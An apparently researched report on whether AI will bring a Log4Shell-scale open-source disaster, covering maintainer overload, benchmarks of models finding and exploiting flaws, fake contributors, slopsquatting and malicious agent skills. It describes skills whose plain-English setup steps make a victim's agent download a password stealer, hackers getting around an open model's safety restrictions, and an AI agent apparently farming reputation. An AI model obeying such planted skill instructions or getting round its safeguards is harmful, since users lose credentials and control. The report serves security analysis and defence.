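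Robinson's worry comes from a different duty, which will require a company that finds a flaw in an open-source component to tell whoever maintains it and share any fix the company has written. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, this duty applies from 11 December 2027. The thousand slightly different fixes that Robinson imagined at KubeCon are therefore mostly a danger for later years, though some companies may start early. Stenberg attributes curl's flood in the autumn of 2026 to people with AI tools and does not mention the Act.

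A thousand fixes would also be easier to handle than a thousand vulnerability reports. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, but the maintainer needs only one good fix and can close the rest unread. Kroah-Hartman said he would love to have this problem, perhaps because reports so often arrive without a fix. As Techzine points out, an attacker could hide a harmful change among the genuine ones, but the maintainer would have to pick that version and then miss the change. The greater risk is that companies facing heavy fines could press a volunteer to choose hastily.

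### Who pays for the work

Few of the companies that use curl help pay for it. Stenberg writes in *curl 8.23.0* that the security team's members are unpaid volunteers. He has worked on curl full time since 2019, and he and a few others earn money by selling support to businesses. No company or foundation owns the project. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, he notes that Apple has included curl in its desktop operating system for 25 years but has never sponsored the project or become a customer.

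In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest. They continued to support paying customers, so worried companies had a reason to start paying, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried, but many of them may not have known about the pause or realized that they were using curl.

The money that does reach open source is very unevenly spread. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, home to Log4j, took in about $2.4 million. Apache looks after some of the most widely used software in the world on less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income. These figures cover whole organisations and do not show what any maintainer earns.

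Stenberg admits he envies projects that once shipped a terrible bug, because some of them then got the money to hire several full-time engineers. OpenSSL fits this pattern, since the industry set up a fund for projects like it only after the Heartbleed bug.

More money would not solve everything. The kernel has far more developers than curl, many of them paid by companies, and in March Kroah-Hartman said that it could handle the increase. Two months later, Torvalds called the kernel's security list unmanageable. According to Samuel, Kroah-Hartman says that separating real bugs from false ones takes great skill in the particular code. A project can't quickly hire people with that skill, because it takes years to acquire.

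AI is also bringing in some help. By late November 2026, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year, and Stenberg thinks AI gave many of them the confidence to try. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel, BPF, recently received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But someone has to review these contributions too, and Stenberg now spends more of his time doing so.

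### Do exhausted maintainers accept malicious changes?

There is strong evidence that maintainers are overloaded, but much weaker evidence for the last step in Robinson's argument, that tired people will let malicious code in. Even the XZ Utils attack doesn't quite fit, because Lasse Collin gave in to pressure to share control with the attacker, who could then add malicious code without approval from him or anyone else.

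Much the same thing had happened in 2018 to event-stream, a JavaScript package with about two million downloads a week. Its maintainer no longer used it and earned nothing from it, and he agreed when a stranger offered to take over. The stranger then added a dependency containing code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet program. Shortly after the XZ Utils discovery in 2024, the OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned of a similar approach. Strangers had emailed OpenJS asking it to make them maintainers of a popular project, and it refused.

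Techzine writes that Robinson's team has since seen people submit bad patches to other projects while groups of fake accounts praised the patches in the comments. It doesn't name the projects or say whether any maintainer accepted the patches, so the report shows that attackers are trying this method but not that maintainers' exhaustion helps it succeed.

Several overloaded projects have become stricter. Curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, and its maintainers still review every change themselves. According to Nesbitt's timeline, the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders, and the terminal program Ghostty adopted a zero-tolerance policy on AI. But these are well-known projects whose leaders write about their decisions. A lone maintainer who accepted a malicious change might never find out, and would have little reason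 to publicise it if they did.

A tired maintainer could introduce a vulnerability without any attacker being involved. In one report, Anthropic advised curl to replace correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. The curl team noticed the mistake, but it was checking 45 reports within days, and a less experienced maintainer might have trusted the advice.

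Overload is more likely to delay fixes than to make a maintainer accept a malicious pull request, and the evidence for delay is stronger. When Stenberg wrote about the 45 findings in mid-November, curl had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs. In December the team put off the next 25 findings until after its release. Stenberg pointed out in April that attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws before projects have time to fix them. A disaster that began this way would look more like Log4Shell than XZ Utils, because no maintainer would have had to accept anything malicious.

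## Do stronger AI models help attackers more than defenders?

Robinson's second reason for worry was that AI models keep getting better at breaking into computers. He told TFiR he doubted that defenders could keep pace. Maintainers, however, can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. In 2026, AI greatly sped up finding and exploiting flaws but did far less to speed up installing fixes, which favours attackers wherever software is slow to update.

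Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. Many flaws only crash a program. An attacker has to write code, called an exploit, that turns the crash into something useful, such as reading passwords or running commands. The exploit usually has to get past several layers of protection. Because exploits were hard to write, users often had weeks to install a fix before anyone attacked them.

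### Finding flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic flaw-finding in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with older tools and worked without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide for maintainers and researchers, says the teams had to release their systems as open source.

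By early 2026, models were finding real flaws in code that experts had checked for years. Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

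In April, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw the model had found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

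Anthropic benefits from such figures because it sells Claude, and a flaw that a model rates as critical may be harmless in practice. Mozilla's repairs are better evidence, because its engineers had to decide that each bug was worth fixing. They fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

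Models kept improving after that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, describes tests in which two OpenAI models tried to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded at 63% and 39%. Neither solved any of the most difficult tasks, which Irregular calls "elite".

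### Writing exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could exploit 898 known flaws: 520 from ordinary programs and libraries, 185 from V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript), and 193 from the Linux kernel. University researchers designed the test, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave them feedback and access to models.

Each model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It then had two hours to read a secret that it could reach only by running code without permission. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model had used the intended flaw.

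They first ran the test with standard protections switched off, including one that shuffles a program's memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. They then switched the protections on and repeated the successful attempts.

| Model | Flaws exploited, protections off | Still exploited, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
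| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was very good at finding flaws in Firefox, but it could exploit fewer than 2% of the flaws in this test. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, exploited 17%. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws worried Anthropic more than its ability to find them, because the model could combine several small advantages into a complete attack.

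The column with protections on is closer to what a real attacker faces, and it shows that decades-old defences still stop most of these exploits. But the test may understate what the best models can do. When Wang and colleagues gave the models six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding well after two hours. The table also leaves out 69 cases in which Mythos Preview reached the secret through a different flaw from the one it was given. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit.

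Exploits were also cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, so each successful exploit cost about $260, including the failures.

All these results come from models without their usual safety filters. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 failed every time, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. However, a criminal would try to trick the filters, and the researchers did not.

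### Breaking into a whole network

An exploit for one program is only part of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can carry out a full break-in on a simulated company network. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

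AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. In December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's count at 12 out of 12. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

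The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also turned off the models' safety filters.

Zero Energy tested company security, so it doesn't directly measure the risk to open-source projects. It matters for Robinson's prediction because he feared an attack that "adjusts automatically". Log4Shell let attackers into thousands of very different networks, but people then had to work out what to do inside each one. A model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities could do much of that work itself, cheaply enough to make even small victims worth attacking.

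### From discovery to a fix

Suppose a criminal and a researcher use the same model to find the same flaw in an open-source library on the same day. The criminal can start writing an exploit at once, but the researcher has to convince the maintainer that the flaw is real. The maintainer then has to write a fix, test it and publish a new release, and users have to install it. AI can shorten each step, but several still require a person to act.

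The best public figures on this delay come from Anthropic (2026), which keeps a running count of the flaws Claude has found in open-source software. By 2 November, Claude had produced 37,966 possible findings. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. The 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix, so it is consistent with curl's experience that most of Anthropic's findings were real bugs but few were vulnerabilities. Anthropic says human checking is the slowest part of its process.

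Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the May figure for the same count, and comparing the two shows how quickly maintainers are keeping up.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

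The share of flaws that were fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, about 21 flaws were reported a day and just over three were fixed. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the reports they already have, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Maintainers are probably doing somewhat better than the overall share of fixed flaws suggests, because they had received many of the reports only recently and tend to fix serious flaws first. As of May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, more than twice the overall share. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. The totals are a little unstable because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

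An unfixed flaw is dangerous only if attackers also find it, which is becoming more likely. VulnCheck, a company that tracks security vulnerabilities, found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Linux developers also see separate researchers finding the same flaws. If honest researchers with similar tools keep doing this, criminals with those tools will find some of the flaws too.

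Defenders do gain time at the discovery stage when they search first. They can examine code before releasing it, while attackers must wait until it is public. They can also keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. These advantages help a project with paid staff, like Firefox, more than a volunteer who already has a queue of reports.

### From a fix to an attack

Anyone can work out what a flaw was by comparing the code before and after the fix. In an open-source project, they can do this before users are protected, because the fixed code is often public for days or weeks before it appears in a release.

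Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to take an expert a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disabled computers in British hospitals, began 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of this time AI removes. They gave models 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the private bug reports that explained them. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and turned eight into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Firefox users would have waited 18 days for the release that contained the first of these fixes. The typical wait in the study was 19 days, which the researchers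 consider fast by industry standards.

The researchers tested Firefox's JavaScript component by itself, so this was not a complete attack on the browser. A real attacker would usually need a second flaw to escape from the browser and reach the rest of the computer. A later study seems to have gone further. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, summarises it in *Open-weight models*. It reported in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had turned published but unreleased fixes into working "one-click exploits" for six Firefox releases. Each cost roughly $1,000. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so an attacker would not need permission from an AI company.

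Keeping source code secret gives only limited protection against this. Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows, giving it only the finished program files. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000.

These laboratory times measure how soon an attacker could have an exploit, not how soon attackers use one. A criminal still has to find victims, reach them and avoid detection. But a project can no longer assume that users have several weeks to install an update.

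AI helps attackers most with flaws that are hard to exploit. It could hardly have made the first wave of attacks on Log4Shell much faster, because exploiting that flaw took only one specially worded line of text. Most flaws are far harder to exploit, so attackers used to ignore many of them, but AI makes more of them worth attacking.

Projects can respond by releasing fixes sooner. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Firefox installs them automatically. Most open-source libraries don't update automatically. A library's maintainer can publish a fix within an hour, but every business that uses the library has to notice the release, test it and rebuild its own product. This last stage takes the longest, and AI has barely changed it. Developers were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j four years after the fix.

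### Has there been an AI-era Log4Shell?

A successor to Log4Shell would be a flaw in widely used open-source code that someone found or exploited with AI and that attackers then used on a large scale in 2026. None of the tests and programmes described so far involved such a flaw.

Some of the flaws on Anthropic's list of published findings could have enabled a major attack. One, marked critical, is in OpenSSL, the library that contained the Heartbleed bug. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, could let an attacker forge the certificates that websites and devices use to prove their identity. The list does not record attacks, so we can't tell from it whether criminals used either flaw.

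The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view of real attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had published fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. By early November, the Linux kernel's developers had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month, but experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, nevertheless warned that such a rise could come within months.

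Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is compatible with the earlier statements because the two concern different things. The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Criminals were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. They had little need for new flaws while so many organisations had left old ones open.

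The evidence up to late November points to more frequent attacks rather than a single flaw on the scale of Log4Shell, but it can't completely rule one out. Victims can usually tell which flaw an attacker used, but not whether a person or a model found it, and an attacker with a valuable zero-day has good reason to use it sparingly.

### Who can use the best models?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but within weeks OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which AISI found was about as good at attacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. However, GPT-5.5 had safety filters, and OpenAI could close the account of anyone who misused it.

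Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain or trick it without anyone watching. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the restrictions of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The NCSC names cheap open models, along with illegal resellers of access to closed ones, as a main reason AI-assisted attacks have become less expensive.

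Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, and the size of the gap determines how long defenders have to prepare. In July, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the estimate did not show whether open models would soon match the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

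Open-weight models have considerably narrowed the gap with closed models in cybersecurity. In May, GLM-5.1 had solved only four of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it solved 105 of 869, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That 12% success rate is close to GPT-5.5's 13%, although the task sets differed slightly. In October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cybersecurity and estimated that it trailed the best closed models by six to seven months.

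The gap between models also depends on the skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws. It trailed both on a test of exploit writing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A criminal with GLM-5.3 might therefore find a flaw as readily as a defender with a better model, but take longer to exploit it.

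If Epoch AI's estimate holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared in November 2026, would arrive in about May or June 2027, too late for Robinson's 2026 prediction. But attackers in late 2026 already have open models about as good as the best closed models from that spring, which were good enough to write exploits from published fixes.

When a new closed model finds a flaw in an open-source library, the gap gives defenders roughly half a year to fix it and get the fix installed before a similar model is available to everyone. That is plenty of time for Firefox's developers, but very little for a business whose software depends on the library through several other packages. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, but two extra weeks would not have helped such a business much.

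Defenders do not have equal access to AI tools either. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that the tools could split open source into projects that can afford them and projects that can't. A criminal who expects to steal $100,000 can justify spending $1,000 on an exploit, but a volunteer who earns nothing from a library has to find the money elsewhere, and then the time to deal with the results.

### Can defenders get ahead?

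The best argument that stronger models favor defenders is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a model that can search the whole program for a few thousand dollars could eventually remove nearly all of them. ISRG guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could eliminate perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. Mozilla is even more hopeful. In an April post quoted in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), it wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", after years in which browser makers had accepted that they could only make attacks expensive, not prevent them.

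Attackers need only one flaw, however, so whether removing 95% is enough depends on how likely they are to find the rest. Suppose a library has 100 serious flaws and its maintainers fix 95. If an attacker's model has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining five, it will find at least one 97% of the time, and the fixes will have achieved almost nothing. But the maintainers' own model missed those five, so an attacker with a similar model will probably miss most of them too. If the chance of finding each is only 5%, the attacker succeeds 23% of the time, compared with more than 99% before the fixes.

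The result therefore depends on whether defenders keep using models at least as good as the attackers'. Searching for flaws once is not enough, because a stronger model appears every few months and may find ones the last model missed. New code and some fixes also introduce new flaws.

ISRG is also optimistic about only part of open source. It expects the vast majority of projects that lack the means or motivation for a thorough search to be "extremely vulnerable", because attacking them will become trivial. A well-run project may still depend on one of these. Many companies didn't know they were using the Log4j library.

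The argument that AI favours attackers rests more on how organisations work than on the technology. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake usually loses a few dollars and can try again, but a hospital whose agent installs a faulty update or disconnects the wrong machine may have to cancel operations. Organisations therefore sensibly want a person to approve such decisions, but the delay gives attackers time.

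Both sides could be right about different software. Browsers and other well-funded projects can search their own code and update users automatically, so they may well be safer at the end of 2026 than at the start. Libraries with one or two volunteers, and old versions that businesses have forgotten to replace, are likely to be more exposed. Heartbleed and Log4Shell both came from this more exposed group, so stronger models make Robinson's fear more plausible even though they help many defenders.

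Robinson is more hopeful than his prediction suggests. The guide he co-wrote in May says AI's effect on open-source security is manageable "with the right practices". According to the guide, basic precautions still work, such as giving each program only the access it needs, and models can help maintainers sort reports and write fixes. This is consistent with his forecast, because the outcome could still be disastrous for people who don't take those precautions. The guide's assessment of the users of open-source software is much less confident. Even with AI tools to produce fixes as soon as reports come in, it says, businesses and organisations "aren't fast enough to update".

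## How can AI be used to slip malicious code into open source?

Attackers can get people to install malicious code without finding a flaw in existing software. They can use AI to create fake contributors who gain maintainers' trust. When AI recommends packages that don't exist, attackers can publish malicious ones under those names. They can also target the add-ons that people install for their coding agents. Researchers have documented real attacks through add-ons and a few through invented package names, but nobody has publicly shown that an AI-made contributor got malicious code into a project.

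### Fake contributors

Whoever was behind the Jia Tan persona had to write useful code and answer emails in a consistent voice for more than two years to get a backdoor into XZ Utils. Because one target took so much work, attackers could pursue very few.

A language model can do most of this work. It can fix small bugs, discuss them politely and write in a different style for each of ten invented people. An attacker who spends five hours a week on one project for two years puts in about 520 hours. Fifty projects would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, but one person supervising a group of agents might manage them all at the same time. The agents would still have to wait while maintainers got to know them.

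Techzine makes a similar argument, adding that maintainers need at least as much effort as before to check whether a contributor is genuine. It gives no figures for the effort on either side. It also gives no evidence that AI was behind the fake accounts that Robinson's team saw praising bad patches on unnamed projects, and people could have run them all by hand.

Attackers used the same method before AI made it easy. A developer quoted by 404 Media said a newcomer submitted an improvement to their project's search feature while unknown accounts pressed the maintainers to accept it. The change contained a flaw that would have let attackers interfere with the project's database, but the maintainers caught it. In 2024, the OpenJS Foundation received cruder emails asking for control of a JavaScript project. They came under different names from overlapping addresses and mentioned urgent vulnerabilities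 without describing any, according to the warning quoted in Schneier on Security's *Other Attempts to Take Over Open Source Projects* (2024). The Linux Foundation says OpenJS noticed a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects, and none of these reports mentions AI.

The best evidence that AI could get malicious code into open source comes from Kai Gritun, an AI agent that was contributing to well-known projects when the security company Socket drew attention to it in February 2026. Human reviewers had accepted its changes, which were harmless and even useful, according to a CSO Online article reproduced on longform.social. The agent also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. Socket suspected it of "reputation farming", which means producing activity to look trustworthy.

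Bennett Pursell, an OpenSSF strategist, had already warned about reputation farming when accounts were leaving useless contributions on other people's projects, and Socket worried then that someone might automate it. The agent Kai Gritun has since earned a reputation with real work, which is much harder to recognise as spam. But its apparent aim was to find customers, and no one has reported that it tried to slip in anything malicious.

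### Invented package names

Language models sometimes output instructions to install packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these package names and waits for a programmer to install it. Nesbitt credits Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, with coining the term in April 2025.

In typosquatting, the older version of this trick, an attacker registers a slight misspelling of a popular package's name and hopes that someone types it. The attacker has to guess which mistakes people will make, and most people type or copy the name correctly. A model's mistakes are easier to predict because it often invents the same package name for different users. An attacker can find those names by prompting the model, without contacting any victims.

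Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent packages in *We Have a Package for You!*, a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They gave programming questions, some from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and others written by a model, to 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. They collected 576,000 answers in Python and JavaScript and checked whether the packages in them existed. An average of 5.2% of the packages from commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which each came from only one model.

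*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It collected 199,840 answers in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries twice in November. Depending on the model, between 3.6 and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek's open model, at 4.8%, was within the range of the others. The commercial models had therefore hardly improved in about two years, but the best open models had caught up with them.

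These rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which came out after the test. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. On the other hand, Churilov tested models answering from memory, while a coding agent can look up a package before recommending it.

All five models invented 104 names in common. These made up 42% of all invented mentions, so an attacker could reach customers of several AI companies by registering a fairly short list. However, four of the names are unavailable because they belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can use. PyPI's security team also told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the names on an earlier list of more than 100 open to registration.

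A mistake left Churilov's list public from 30 April to 7 November, which let him check whether publishing such names attracts attackers. In that time, somebody registered one of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a rise to about 10%.

Of the 25 new packages, one contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, which might belong to attackers, researchers or people who liked the name. He also found that the models still suggested at least 23 names that attackers had used to publish malware before the registries removed it.

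Suppose programmers receive a million package recommendations and 4% of them use names the AI invented. If every invented name is equally common, about 440 of those 40,000 recommendations will point to a package that someone has since registered, and about 18 will point to the one package known to contain malware. The number pointing to malware could be higher, because nobody has checked most of the new packages and a sensible attacker would choose the names models repeat most often. Even so, most programmers who follow a bad recommendation will get an error message.

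Some models and tasks carry more risk. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on users' own computers with 300 questions, some of them deliberate bait. Half of the wrong package names the models gave already belonged to poor-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, so checking that a package exists would not have protected the user. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) prompted six models for the addresses of projects' source code. They were wrong 92.4% of the time for projects published in 2025, compared with 0.9% for those from before 2019, presumably because the older addresses appeared many times in their training data and the models had to guess the new ones.

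Criminals have tried slopsquatting at least once on a large scale. In October 2025, the security company Koi described PhantomRaven, a group of npm packages that stole developers' passwords and keys. Koi says the attackers chose package names that AI assistants invent. According to Endor Labs, the first wave had at least 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Endor Labs later found 88 more packages, 81 of them still on npm. These figures don't measure how many victims were following a model's advice.

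### The 27.76% hallucination rate

Open Source For You's article on Robinson's KubeCon talk mentions "a 27.76% hallucination rate" without explaining what it measures or quoting Robinson on it. The figure has nothing to do with invented package names, although it seems to mean that more than a quarter of the packages AI recommends don't exist because it appears next to a warning about slopsquatting.

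Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on 36,870 real package upgrades. Sonatype asked the model which version of each package to upgrade to, without giving it access to the registries. In 27.76% of cases, the model named a version that did not exist, though the package itself was real.

Attackers can't exploit an invented version number as they can an invented package name. Anyone can register an unused package name, but only someone with the right key can publish a new version of an existing package. If GPT-5 recommends version 4.8 of a library whose latest version is 4.6, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes.

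GPT-5's stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether a version was real. When it expressed high confidence, only 1.7% of the versions were imaginary, compared with 19% at medium and 47% at low. But it expressed high confidence in fewer than 4% of its answers.

Robinson probably knew what the number meant, because Brian Fox of Sonatype told him on the OpenSSF podcast that models recommend non-existent versions about 30% of the time. The figure is also out of date. Sonatype repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*. Without live data, even the best of them made up about 6% of their recommendations, according to BriefGlance's *AI Coding Safety*. That is less than a quarter of GPT-5's rate.

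More seriously, Sonatype found that GPT-5 also recommended real releases of two JavaScript packages, color and color-string, that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. The attack happened after the model's training ended, so its training data could not have included it. In 345 cases, following GPT-5's advice would have made a component less secure. Sonatype sells a service that gives models live data about packages, so it has a reason to stress the errors they make without it.

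### The 128 names with 121,539 downloads

Nesbitt's timeline correctly reports that 128 "phantom" npm packages had 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026, but it wrongly labels them slopsquatting. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen (2026) explains that he found the names in the instructions and scripts of existing npm packages, where people had written commands that referred to packages nobody had ever published. His employer, the security company Aikido, then registered the names to keep attackers from using them.

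Models may well repeat some of these names because they learn from the same instructions. Eriksen did not test this, and his figures show only how often someone or something tried to use the names.

Security scanners account for a small part of the total. Eriksen says each new release of a package gets 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and services that copy the registry. If each of the 128 packages had one release, that would be 7,700 to 12,800 downloads, or 6 to 11% of the total. The share would be larger if packages had several releases.

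Scanners account for a much larger share of downloads for the less popular names. Eriksen gives separate figures for 14 of the 128 names. Together these had 108,161 downloads, of which three names accounted for 96,103. The other 114 had 13,378 downloads in total, an average of 117 each. Scanners alone would produce almost that many, so perhaps only a dozen of the 128 names had many real users.

It isn't possible to tell how many of the remaining downloads came from people. A build pipeline that fetches a package 20 times a day will download it about 3,600 times in six months, so 13 such pipelines could explain nearly all of the 48,356 downloads of the most popular name. Downloads fell over Christmas, which fits either explanation because pipelines also run less when programmers are on holiday. The difference may not matter much to an attacker, because pipelines often hold more valuable keys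 than a programmer's laptop does.

### Malicious skills for coding agents

A skill is an add-on, mainly written instructions and sometimes code, that an AI agent uses to do a particular job, such as editing video or managing a company's accounts. People share skills through public registries such as ClawHub, for OpenClaw users, and skills.sh, owned by the web company Vercel.

Before AI agents, an attacker had to write a harmful program and persuade a person to run it, or hide it in a package where a scanner might find it. With a skill, the attacker can write the harmful step in plain English and have the victim's agent carry it out. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill is not isolated from the agent that uses it. A malicious skill can therefore use any file, password or account that the agent can.

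The number of malicious skills grew quickly in 2026, but the number of harmless ones grew faster. Koi (2026) counted malicious skills on ClawHub twice early in the year. The security company ESET examined a much larger collection of skills from several registries between March and May and published the results in July in *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026).

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
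|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Just under 8% |
| ESET, March | About 60,000 | About 600 | 1% |
| ESET, May | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |

The two companies looked at different registries and may define "malicious" differently, so the drop from 8% to 1% may not be real. But the malicious share also fell within each company's figures. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the number of malicious skills ESET found rose fivefold, but doesn't mention that the number examined rose fifteenfold.

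Some of the skills that ESET calls malicious are designed to help the person who installs them attack other people's networks, not to harm that person, and professionals who test security with permission use similar tools. ESET classed another 25,000 skills as suspicious, often because they downloaded other software or hid part of what they did, but harmless skills may do the same. Snyk (2026), another security company, warned in February that a newly installed skill had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, though such a flaw may be accidental.

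The clearest single attack took place in July. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone copied Paperclip, an open-source AI tool, and published the copy under a very similar name. Its skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were at first exact copies of the real ones. On 11 July, after the skills had been installed thousands of times, the attacker added setup instructions that made agents download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The skills stayed on the site's list of popular downloads for much of the month. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity in early August.

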